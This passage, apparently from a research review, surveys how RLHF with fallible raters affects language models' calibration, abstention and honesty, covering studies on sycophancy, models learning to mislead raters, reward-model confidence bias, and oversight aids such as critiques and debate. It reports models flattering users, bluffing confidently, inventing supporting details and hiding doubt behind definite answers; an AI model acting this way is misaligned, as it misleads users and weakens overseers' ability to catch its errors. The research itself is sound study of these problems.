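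Preference labels lead to a similar result. Suppose raters choose an answer they believe is right over "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" over an answer they believe is wrong equally often. If they never made mistakes, the threshold would be 50%. If they mistake 40% of wrong answers for right ones, they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 59% of the time, and the threshold under the Bradley–Terry formula falls to 11%.

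Missed errors do less damage when a model has to answer every question. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with an unreliable checker and no option to abstain. In their theory, accuracy keeps rising as long as the checker is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one, and the checker's mistakes only slow the improvement. This prediction fitted their experiments, in which they deliberately corrupted the rewards for a small model that wrote Python programs. Raters who approve every right answer and 60% of wrong ones could therefore make a model more accurate while teaching it never to abstain. The theory also requires the model to produce the right answer occasionally. On questions where it never does, training has no right answer to reinforce, and the model should abstain.

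### How many wrong answers people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often people approve a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. For a reading test, they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For a programming test, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

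The raters stated how confident they were that the model was right, choosing from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval. The researchers set the pay to discourage 50%, the "unsure" option. In the programming task, raters who chose 0% or 100% earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who chose 25% or 75% earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming moderate confidence and $2 by choosing "unsure". Shah and Zhou's payment rule instead encourages raters to admit doubt. Since "unsure" did not count as approval, this pay scheme may have led some raters to approve answers they were unsure about.

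RLHF made raters approve the model's work more often overall, although the work was hardly more accurate. The table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The thresholds come from the simple formula.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved | Threshold before | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 15% | None |
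| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 6% | None |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 29% | 4% |

The reading figures come from a task with two options, which limits what they show about abstention. A rater guessing at random would approve half of the wrong answers, so 41.0% is only a little better than chance. A model guessing at random would be right half the time, so even perfect raters would give it no reason to abstain under these rewards. On an open question, such as who wrote an obscure paper, a random name is almost certainly wrong, so a low threshold for answering would do much more harm. Raters might also catch a different share of wrong answers on open questions.

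A later check of the code casts doubt on the explanation for the rise in approval. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training program cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading examples lacked enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were given no passages at all. In the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, the reviewers fixed these problems and switched to a newer base model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters also work with limited information.

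The 41.0% figure describes raters' performance before RLHF, so the faulty training didn't affect it. The rise to 65.1% is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it may show what happens when neither the model nor the reward model can tell which answer is right. An honest model would abstain in that situation, but this one had to choose an answer.

Raters also rejected some right answers, which the simple formula doesn't account for. In the Chatbot Arena setting, their verdicts were wrong 40.8% of the time before training and 48.2% afterwards, while ICLR Blogposts reports that the model's accuracy was about 52% before and 50% after. These figures imply that raters rejected roughly 35% of right answers before training and 26% afterwards. Accounting for these rejections raises the initial threshold from 6% to about 18%. After training, a right answer would earn about 0.48 points on average and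 a wrong one 0.40, so guessing would still always earn more on average than abstaining.

A developer who knew m, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, could compensate by raising the penalty for rejected answers. If raters approve 41% of wrong answers, a penalty of 2.4 points restores the threshold to 50%. If approval then rises to 65.1% during training, the same penalty gives a threshold of only about 15%, and restoring it to 50% would take a penalty of 4.7 points. The developer would therefore have to keep measuring m as the model changed, using questions with known answers.

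### Assertive errors

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive texts. The table shows how large this effect can be. It gives the share of texts, excluding refusals, that crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error.

| Style of the text | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
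| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they missed about 91% of the faulty authoritative texts, 79% of the ordinary ones and 43% of the cautious ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only a sample. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, so they had little reason to look for long. If they approved every text in which they found no error, a model writing in the authoritative or ordinary style would always score better by guessing than by declining to answer. In the cautious style, guessing would score better only if the chance of being right was above about 12%. Training could therefore favour an assertive style even if raters did not mind hedging words, because the model would be penalised for fewer of its errors in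 that style.

Hosking and colleagues also showed crowdworkers texts that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have judged the facts partly by their general impression of the text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, none of which guarantees that a claim is true.

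### Agreeable falsehoods

A wrong answer is also easier to miss if it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, in which one corrected the user and explained why and the other argued convincingly for the misconception. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

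The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so wanting their own opinions confirmed can't fully explain their choices. They often couldn't tell which argument was sound. The false replies were also unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts, so ordinary wrong answers should be easier to spot.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on both human and AI judgements, made similar mistakes. It preferred a false reply that agreed with the user to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false reply 45% of the time. When researchers used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to flatter, about 75% of the chosen replies on the hardest misconceptions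 did not correct the user. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%. None of these comparisons included "I don't know", so they don't show whether the reward model would also prefer a false reply that agrees with the user to an abstention.

In ordinary preference data, the pull towards agreement is weaker. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined this dataset and two others, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where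 agreement was appropriate. So developers can't assume that all preference data teaches flattery, though the risk is greatest for claims that raters can't check.

### Time, practice and expertise

Giving raters more time may not be enough on its own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to review code written by ChatGPT, into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, yet they caught far fewer bugs than AI reviewers did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Reviewers could decline tasks but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

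Experts can miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If raters made mistakes at these rates when judging a model's answers, a wrong answer would still earn 0.12 points on average, and guessing would always have a higher expected score than not answering. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they noticed a problem.

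Practice helped more in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after members of the same pool had gained experience. In the first round, taking the majority verdict of about five raters raised accuracy to 80.6%. Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the researchers asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as an error.

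Checklists are cheaper than experts or practice. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores reflected particular kinds of error more closely when they came from people who had first checked the text for those errors. But a checklist can't help if the rater misses a factual mistake and marks the text as accurate.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of any of these aids. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually right. A rater who accepted all its answers would score 75% and miss every error. As models improve, such a rater's accuracy rises, but m stays at 100% and the model learns never to abstain. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

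### Evidence without a verdict

Raters can also use an AI system to gather evidence. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. They showed different parts of its output to different groups. The comparison covered 280 difficult sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

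Raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations, the only form of help that produced a statistically significant gain. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. They did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters). Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached around 85% when it was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

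Accuracy was highest when the fact-checker judged the sentences on which it was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotations decided the other 15%. This combination judged 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. In the later round, with more practised raters, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. An aid that works for new raters may therefore need replacing as they improve.

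### Critiques written by AI

A critique shows the rater where to look for flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People who were given a model's list of possible flaws in a summary found about 50% more flaws than people without the list. In summaries that people had written to mislead, readers with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. The gain is large, but a reader who would have caught 40% of these flaws unaided would catch 60% with critiques and still miss 40%.

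McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, and ran it on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Even so, raters had approved many faulty answers in real training data, and most of those tasks did not involve code.

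Critics also invent problems. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but they also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than the critic did by itself. For abstention, some false alarms may be acceptable. Suppose unaided raters approve every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so the threshold is zero. If critiques reduce missed errors to 20% but lead raters to reject 10% of right answers, the threshold rises to 43%. If false alarms become more common than missed errors, the threshold passes 50% and the model starts to abstain too much. McAleese and colleagues did not test what a model learns from labels made with critiques, because training models for that comparison would have been too expensive.

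### Two models arguing

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and people who weren't experts in the subjects. Before and after the discussion, each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development.

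| Help given to human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with several judges and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The researchers included a single adviser to imitate the feedback in ordinary RLHF, where a rater hears only one side. Debate worked better, but even the best arrangement left more than a third of the verdicts wrong, compared with the half expected from guessing between two options. The starting figures were low partly because the study balanced people who held a false belief about the topic against people who held a true one.

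Other experiments have been less encouraging. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw two opposing arguments did no better than unaided raters. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

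Stronger models may also make missed errors more common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, in all of which success became less likely as the supervised model grew stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model. A developer who has measured how many errors raters miss with one model can't assume that the figure, or the abstention threshold based on it, will hold for the next model.

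## Measured effects on calibration and honesty

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, asking it how sure it is, or counting how often it abstains. These measures can give different results. Suppose a model gives the name "Jacob Devlin" a probability of 55%, tells the user that it is 95% sure, and never says "I don't know." Its probabilities may be well calibrated even though its stated confidence is far too high. Human feedback can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

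### Probabilities inside the model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer option. It then grouped the options by probability and checked what share of each group was correct. The shares closely matched the probabilities before post-training (all training after next-word prediction, including RLHF), but much less closely afterwards. The comparison uses one test and combines several stages of training, so it doesn't show how much of the decline in calibration came from human ratings.

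A likely cause is that the two kinds of training have different goals. Next-word prediction uses a proper loss, meaning one that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If one answer is right in 70% of similar cases, the model does best to give it a probability of 70%. A reward for good answers is highest when the model always gives its most likely answer, so reinforcement learning pushes the 70% towards 100%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The version that had also gone through DPO, which uses preference labels, was significantly miscalibrated. The original model and a version trained only on demonstrations, both of which used a proper loss, were better calibrated.

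In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an RLHF model that had looked very poorly calibrated became fairly well calibrated on three tests when they set its temperature to 2.5. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme. With a temperature of 2.5 and two possible answers, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%, 95% becomes 76%, and 50% stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that temperature can't fix.

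Adjusting the temperature changes a model's confidence scores, but when each question has two possible answers, it doesn't change their order. A developer who lets the model answer only the 70% of questions it is most confident about would therefore select the same questions before and after the correction. If RLHF mainly exaggerates confidence, the model loses little of its ability to abstain well. But adjusting the temperature can't separate right answers from wrong ones again if RLHF has raised confidence more in the wrong ones.

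More recent studies, including *SupportCal* (2026), still find that post-training often leaves a model less well calibrated than the base model it started from. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) therefore used a base model as a reference to correct GPT-4o without any labelled answers, which reduced the calibration error from 21.2 points to 7.0. The method chooses a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence close to the base model's. It uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer, because when they disagree, the base model's confidence is about a different answer. *SupportCal* found that including some of these disagreements can improve calibration further, but that the benefit shrinks as nearly all of them are included.

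Post-training doesn't always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions had lower calibration error, and their confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, across model sizes and on all three confidence measures.

Some of the overconfidence that researchers measure in chatbots may come from the chat format rather than from human ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested chat models only in conversation, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of the format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same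 answer presented as the user's.

### Confidence stated in numbers

A user normally sees none of these probabilities, but can ask a model how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested how well calibrated the replies are. They estimated each model's probabilities by sampling ten answers to a question and counting how often the most common one appeared. They also asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was right, or for four guesses with a probability for each. The table shows calibration error in points on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science exam questions (SciQ).

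| Model | Trivia: sampled | Trivia: stated | Science: sampled | Science: stated | Science: stated with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.0 | 6.8 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| Claude 2 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama 2-70B-Chat | 15.1 | 7.1 | 26.6 | 19.6 | 10.5 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, especially when the model had to name alternatives first. Psychologists have found that considering alternatives also makes people less overconfident. Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered did not improve calibration.

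These figures compare two measurements of the same trained model, so they don't show that RLHF improved stated confidence. Lower calibration error also didn't always make the confidence more useful. Tian and colleagues calculated how accurate each model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, combining the results for every level of coverage (the share of questions answered). For Llama 2 on trivia, this score was 0.865 with sampled probabilities but 0.793 with stated ones, even though the stated ones had half the calibration error. The stated probabilities were closer to the model's average accuracy but a worse guide to which questions it should decline.

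Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared models before and after preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer. Models trained only on demonstrations gave a range of ratings, while those also trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ones.

The researchers suspected that reward models favor stated confidence, so they added random confidence ratings to existing replies. Given two copies of the same reply, reward models consistently preferred the one rated 7 to 10 over the one rated 0 to 3, even when that reply was the rejected one in the original dataset. Adding high ratings to rejected replies and low ratings to chosen ones made the reward models prefer many more of the rejected replies. The comparison between copies is cleaner evidence of a bias than counts of hedging words in preference data, because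 only the rating differed.

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low ratings:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply with high rating preferred to its copy with low rating) − ln P(rejected reply with low rating preferred to its copy with high rating)

The loss is low only if the reward model prefers high confidence for good replies and low confidence for poor ones.

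The second correction leaves the reward model alone. During reinforcement learning, a program removes the confidence rating from the reply before the reward model scores it, then adjusts the score. If r is the score, r_avg is a running average of recent scores and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, then

reward = r + 2 × (r − r_avg) × (c − 0.5)

If the average is 1, the rewards are:

| Score without the rating | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 10% confidence |
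|---|---|---|
| 2 (a good reply) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 (a poor reply) | −0.8 | 0.8 |

This discourages confidence in poor replies but doesn't teach a model to state its confidence accurately. Suppose a reply has a 70% chance of scoring 1 above average and a 30% chance of scoring 1 below. The average adjustment is then 0.8 × (c − 0.5), which is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, is 100%. Both corrections also rely on preference labels or reward scores to identify good replies. If raters and the reward model miss a factual error, the model gets a higher reward for stating it confidently.

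The next table gives calibration error in points, followed by accuracy, for Llama3-8B answering without written reasoning.

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 9.3 / 87.3% | 20.8 / 71.8% | 46.1 / 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 6.8 / 91.1% | 17.3 / 76.4% | 42.5 / 46.5% |
| RLHF with retrained reward model | 2.7 / 89.8% | 12.1 / 77.1% | 39.9 / 47.0% |
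| RLHF with adjusted rewards | 3.2 / 90.6% | 4.6 / 77.0% | 34.9 / 44.6% |

Both corrections reduced calibration error with little change in accuracy. With ordinary RLHF, this model's error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered six datasets with and without written reasoning, so the table doesn't support Leng and colleagues' statement that RLHF made calibration worse. For Mistral-7B, the other model they tested, the error rose slightly on most datasets when the model answered without written reasoning.

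Higher accuracy can explain the falls in calibration error. On CommonsenseQA, ordinary RLHF raised accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered calibration error by 3.5. A model whose stated confidence is always high becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The best-calibrated version on this dataset gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 59% for the version trained only on demonstrations. On school maths problems answered without written working, the model was right about 11% of the time, and even the better correction left a calibration error of 80 points.

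How models express doubt in words is a separate question. Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF models used more words of certainty than of doubt even at the maximum temperature. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some models, words of certainty and doubt matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, while in others the relationship was reversed.

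### Abstention at each stage of training

A well-calibrated model won't necessarily abstain well, even if it has had no human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on which their largest base model was well calibrated and replaced the last option with "none of the above". The model was biased against this option, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurements of abstention. It combines 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and says the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model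 abstains. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and agreed with people 88% of the time.

To separate the effects of the training stages, the researchers tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage. The table gives averages across the datasets, with accuracy measured on answerable questions.

| Stage of training | 8B: accuracy | 8B: recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: recall |
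|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| After demonstrations | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| After preference labels | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| After verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

Preference training raised abstention recall by ten points in both model sizes. This is surprising, since people in other studies rated an "unable to answer" reply below a false answer. The benchmark's broad definition of abstention may explain the gain. It includes correcting a false premise, asking for a missing detail or giving several viewpoints, and raters may like such replies much more than a bare "I don't know".

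The one large exception to the average results was recall on questions with missing facts, like the one about the dog. It dropped sharply when the 8B model learned from demonstrations, and was still lower at the end of training than in the base model. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations contained few questions of this kind. A model that mostly sees complete questions followed by complete answers may learn to fill in whatever is missing.

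The researchers also conclude that verifiable rewards harm abstention, but the drops in the table, two points and one point, are small given the judge's errors. The judge also saw the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain. Its instructions warned that the label could be wrong, but the label may still have influenced its verdicts on borderline replies.

Their evidence on reasoning models is stronger. They compared two models trained to write out long reasoning with the models each was built on. DeepSeek R1 Distill was more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B (81% against 78%), but its recall was lower (46% against 66%). s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen2.5 32B (80% against 75%), but its recall was also lower (43% against 71%). Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and sometimes less likely. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model,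 had higher recall than either, at 66%, with 80% accuracy.

Despite the fall in recall, the models seemed to notice the problem. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt or mentioned missing information, but the final answer was still definite. In some cases the model invented the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt that described when to say "I don't know" or ask for clarification, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often on the questions that called for it, with few additional unnecessary abstentions.

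All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) had a recall of 68%, and the smallest (8 billion) had 66%, so greater size alone seems unlikely to have solved the problem since then.

### Rewarding the effect on a reader

A model's words are useful if they lead people to trust its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. Some researchers train models toward this goal by rewarding a reply according to what a reader concludes from it, so they don't have to decide in advance which words should express which level of confidence.

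Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B to write calibrated paragraphs. The model was given a trivia question with a known answer and wrote a paragraph about the question's topic. A reader then saw the paragraph and the question, and assigned a probability to each possible answer. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

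With the logarithmic reward, the model's average reward is highest when the reader's confidence equals the model's own chance of being right. This isn't true of Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward. Suppose the model has grounds to believe that one of two answers is right with probability 60%. If its paragraph leads the reader to assign 60% and 40%, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67. Leading the reader to 90% and 10% lowers the average to −0.98, because the large losses when the favored answer is wrong outweigh the small gains when it is right. At 50% and 50%, the average is −0.69.

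To teach Llama 2 to express doubt before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the base model write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merged them into one summary, with confidence levels based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would give Alt-J a much higher confidence. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to imitate these summaries. During reinforcement learning, a program that imitated a reader's forecasts replaced human readers, because asking people about every paragraph would have been too expensive.

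The researchers told human participants in the evaluation to ignore what they already knew and rely on the paragraph. The participants' forecasts were significantly better calibrated with the new model than with one trained only to be factually correct, and at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to questions on biomedicine and to biographies of 500 people, although the model had been trained only on trivia.

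One sample biography, of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, gives 75% confidence that he worked as a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and gives his birthplace, with uncertainty, as Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so the uncertainty is appropriate, but both suggested birthplaces are wrong. The model's biographies also contained more vague claims, such as that Byrne had a profound impact on the sport. Vague claims are easier to get right, and Band and colleagues think they explain part of the gain in accuracy.

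Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, used a simpler test of whether a listener accepts an answer. Mistral-7B wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model played the listener and estimated how likely it was to accept each reply. Because this copy might know the answer, a program replaced the answer itself with a placeholder, leaving only the wording and supporting details. The researchers then ranked the replies to each question:

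| The answer is | The listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Joint first |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Joint first |
| Right | Rejects it | Third |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Last |

After training with DPO on about 14,000 preference pairs derived from rankings, several models hedged more when they were unsure and sometimes said "I don't know", although no rule rewarded abstention directly. When they were right, they used a more authoritative tone and gave more detail.

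In LACIE's test on 100 trivia questions, human annotators accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, without rejecting significantly more right ones. In RLHF, the abstention threshold falls when raters approve wrong answers. If raters approve 40% of wrong answers, the simple formula for fallible raters gives a threshold of 17%. If they approve 47% fewer, or about 21% of wrong answers, the threshold rises to 37%. LACIE's annotators judged short trivia answers, so raters of longer replies might benefit less.

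LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects equally with a right answer that the listener accepts. A model that can answer correctly would therefore incur no penalty for giving a wrong answer in a doubtful tone. Developers using this method need to check accuracy as well, or rank right answers first.

The method also needs reference answers to distinguish well-founded confidence from bluffing. Before training, the models sometimes supported their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film at the cinema. Training that rewarded only acceptance would encourage such inventions.

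### Accuracy, errors and abstention together

A single score can hide a gain on one of these measures that comes with a larger loss on another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, and so favour models that guess. Recall of abstentions favours models that decline too often, because a model that declines every question gets full marks. A useful report therefore gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions.

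Terven and colleagues (October 2026) provide enough figures to do this for Qwen3-14B on trivia. They compared the model's own decisions with two ways of filtering its answers. The first filter uses the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, adjusted on 500 questions with known answers. The second uses the separately trained scorer described earlier. The last two columns give the total score if a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses either 1 point or 3.

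| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 45 | 34 | 21 | 11 | −57 |
| Filter using the model's own probability | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Filter using the trained scorer | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 | 22 | 13 |

The unfiltered model ranks first on accuracy alone. If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, the unfiltered model and the first filter score equally. If an error loses three times as many, the unfiltered model scores far below one that never answers. The trained scorer is best under both rules, giving 11 more right answers than the first filter with about the same number of errors.

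Mohamadi and colleagues warned leading models of 2025 that errors would be penalized, but the models still almost never abstained. Models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were among the least responsive, and some became less accurate as the stated penalty rose.

Ordinary use can be harder than a benchmark. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots a passage from a news article and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its replies, and never declined to answer. ChatGPT has changed since then, so these figures describe the problem only as it was in early 2025.

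### More abstention or more honesty

A model that says "I don't know" more often may be reporting its uncertainty more honestly, or it may have learned to use the phrase on certain kinds of question, whether or not it can answer them correctly. The abstention rate can't distinguish these possibilities. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, one kind of training could make it abstain on the 40 it gets wrong, while another could make it abstain on 40 that include many it gets right, and the abstention rate would be 40% in both cases.

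| | Right answers kept | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains mostly when it would be wrong | 54 | 6 | 34 | 6 |
| Abstains at random | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 |

Researchers can ask a model for its best guess on the questions it declined and compare the accuracy of these guesses with that of its voluntary answers. If the guesses are right just as often, the abstentions contain no information about what the model knows.

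Abstaining when it is likely to be wrong does not show that a model is honest, because a consistently mistaken model can be wrong without being dishonest. A better test of honesty compares abstentions with a separate measure of the model's confidence, such as how often its sampled answers agree. Researchers would measure both on the same questions before and after training. If training has made the model more honest, abstentions should increase mainly on questions where its confidence is low, but if it has only learned to say a phrase such as "I don't know", they should increase about equally where its confidence is high.

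The questions in this comparison should also look alike. Mohamadi and colleagues' models abstained far more on hard logic puzzles than on easy ones, but a model might recognise a hard puzzle from its wording without trying to solve it. Questions such as "Who wrote this paper?", asked about papers the model knows and papers it doesn't, offer fewer such clues.

Existing results suggest that the effect of abstention training on honesty will vary between models. Some reasoning models expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. Training them to abstain in those cases would make them more honest, because their responses would then reflect the doubt they had already expressed.

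In other cases the signal may not carry over to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer to a trivia question. Its predictions were very well calibrated on other trivia. On other types of task, they still helped to separate questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. On a test that required the model to supply the last word of a passage, its predictions were low for almost every passage. A model that abstained based on these predictions would say "I don't know" to many questions it could have answered. Training the predictor on all the task types together fixed the problem on that test.
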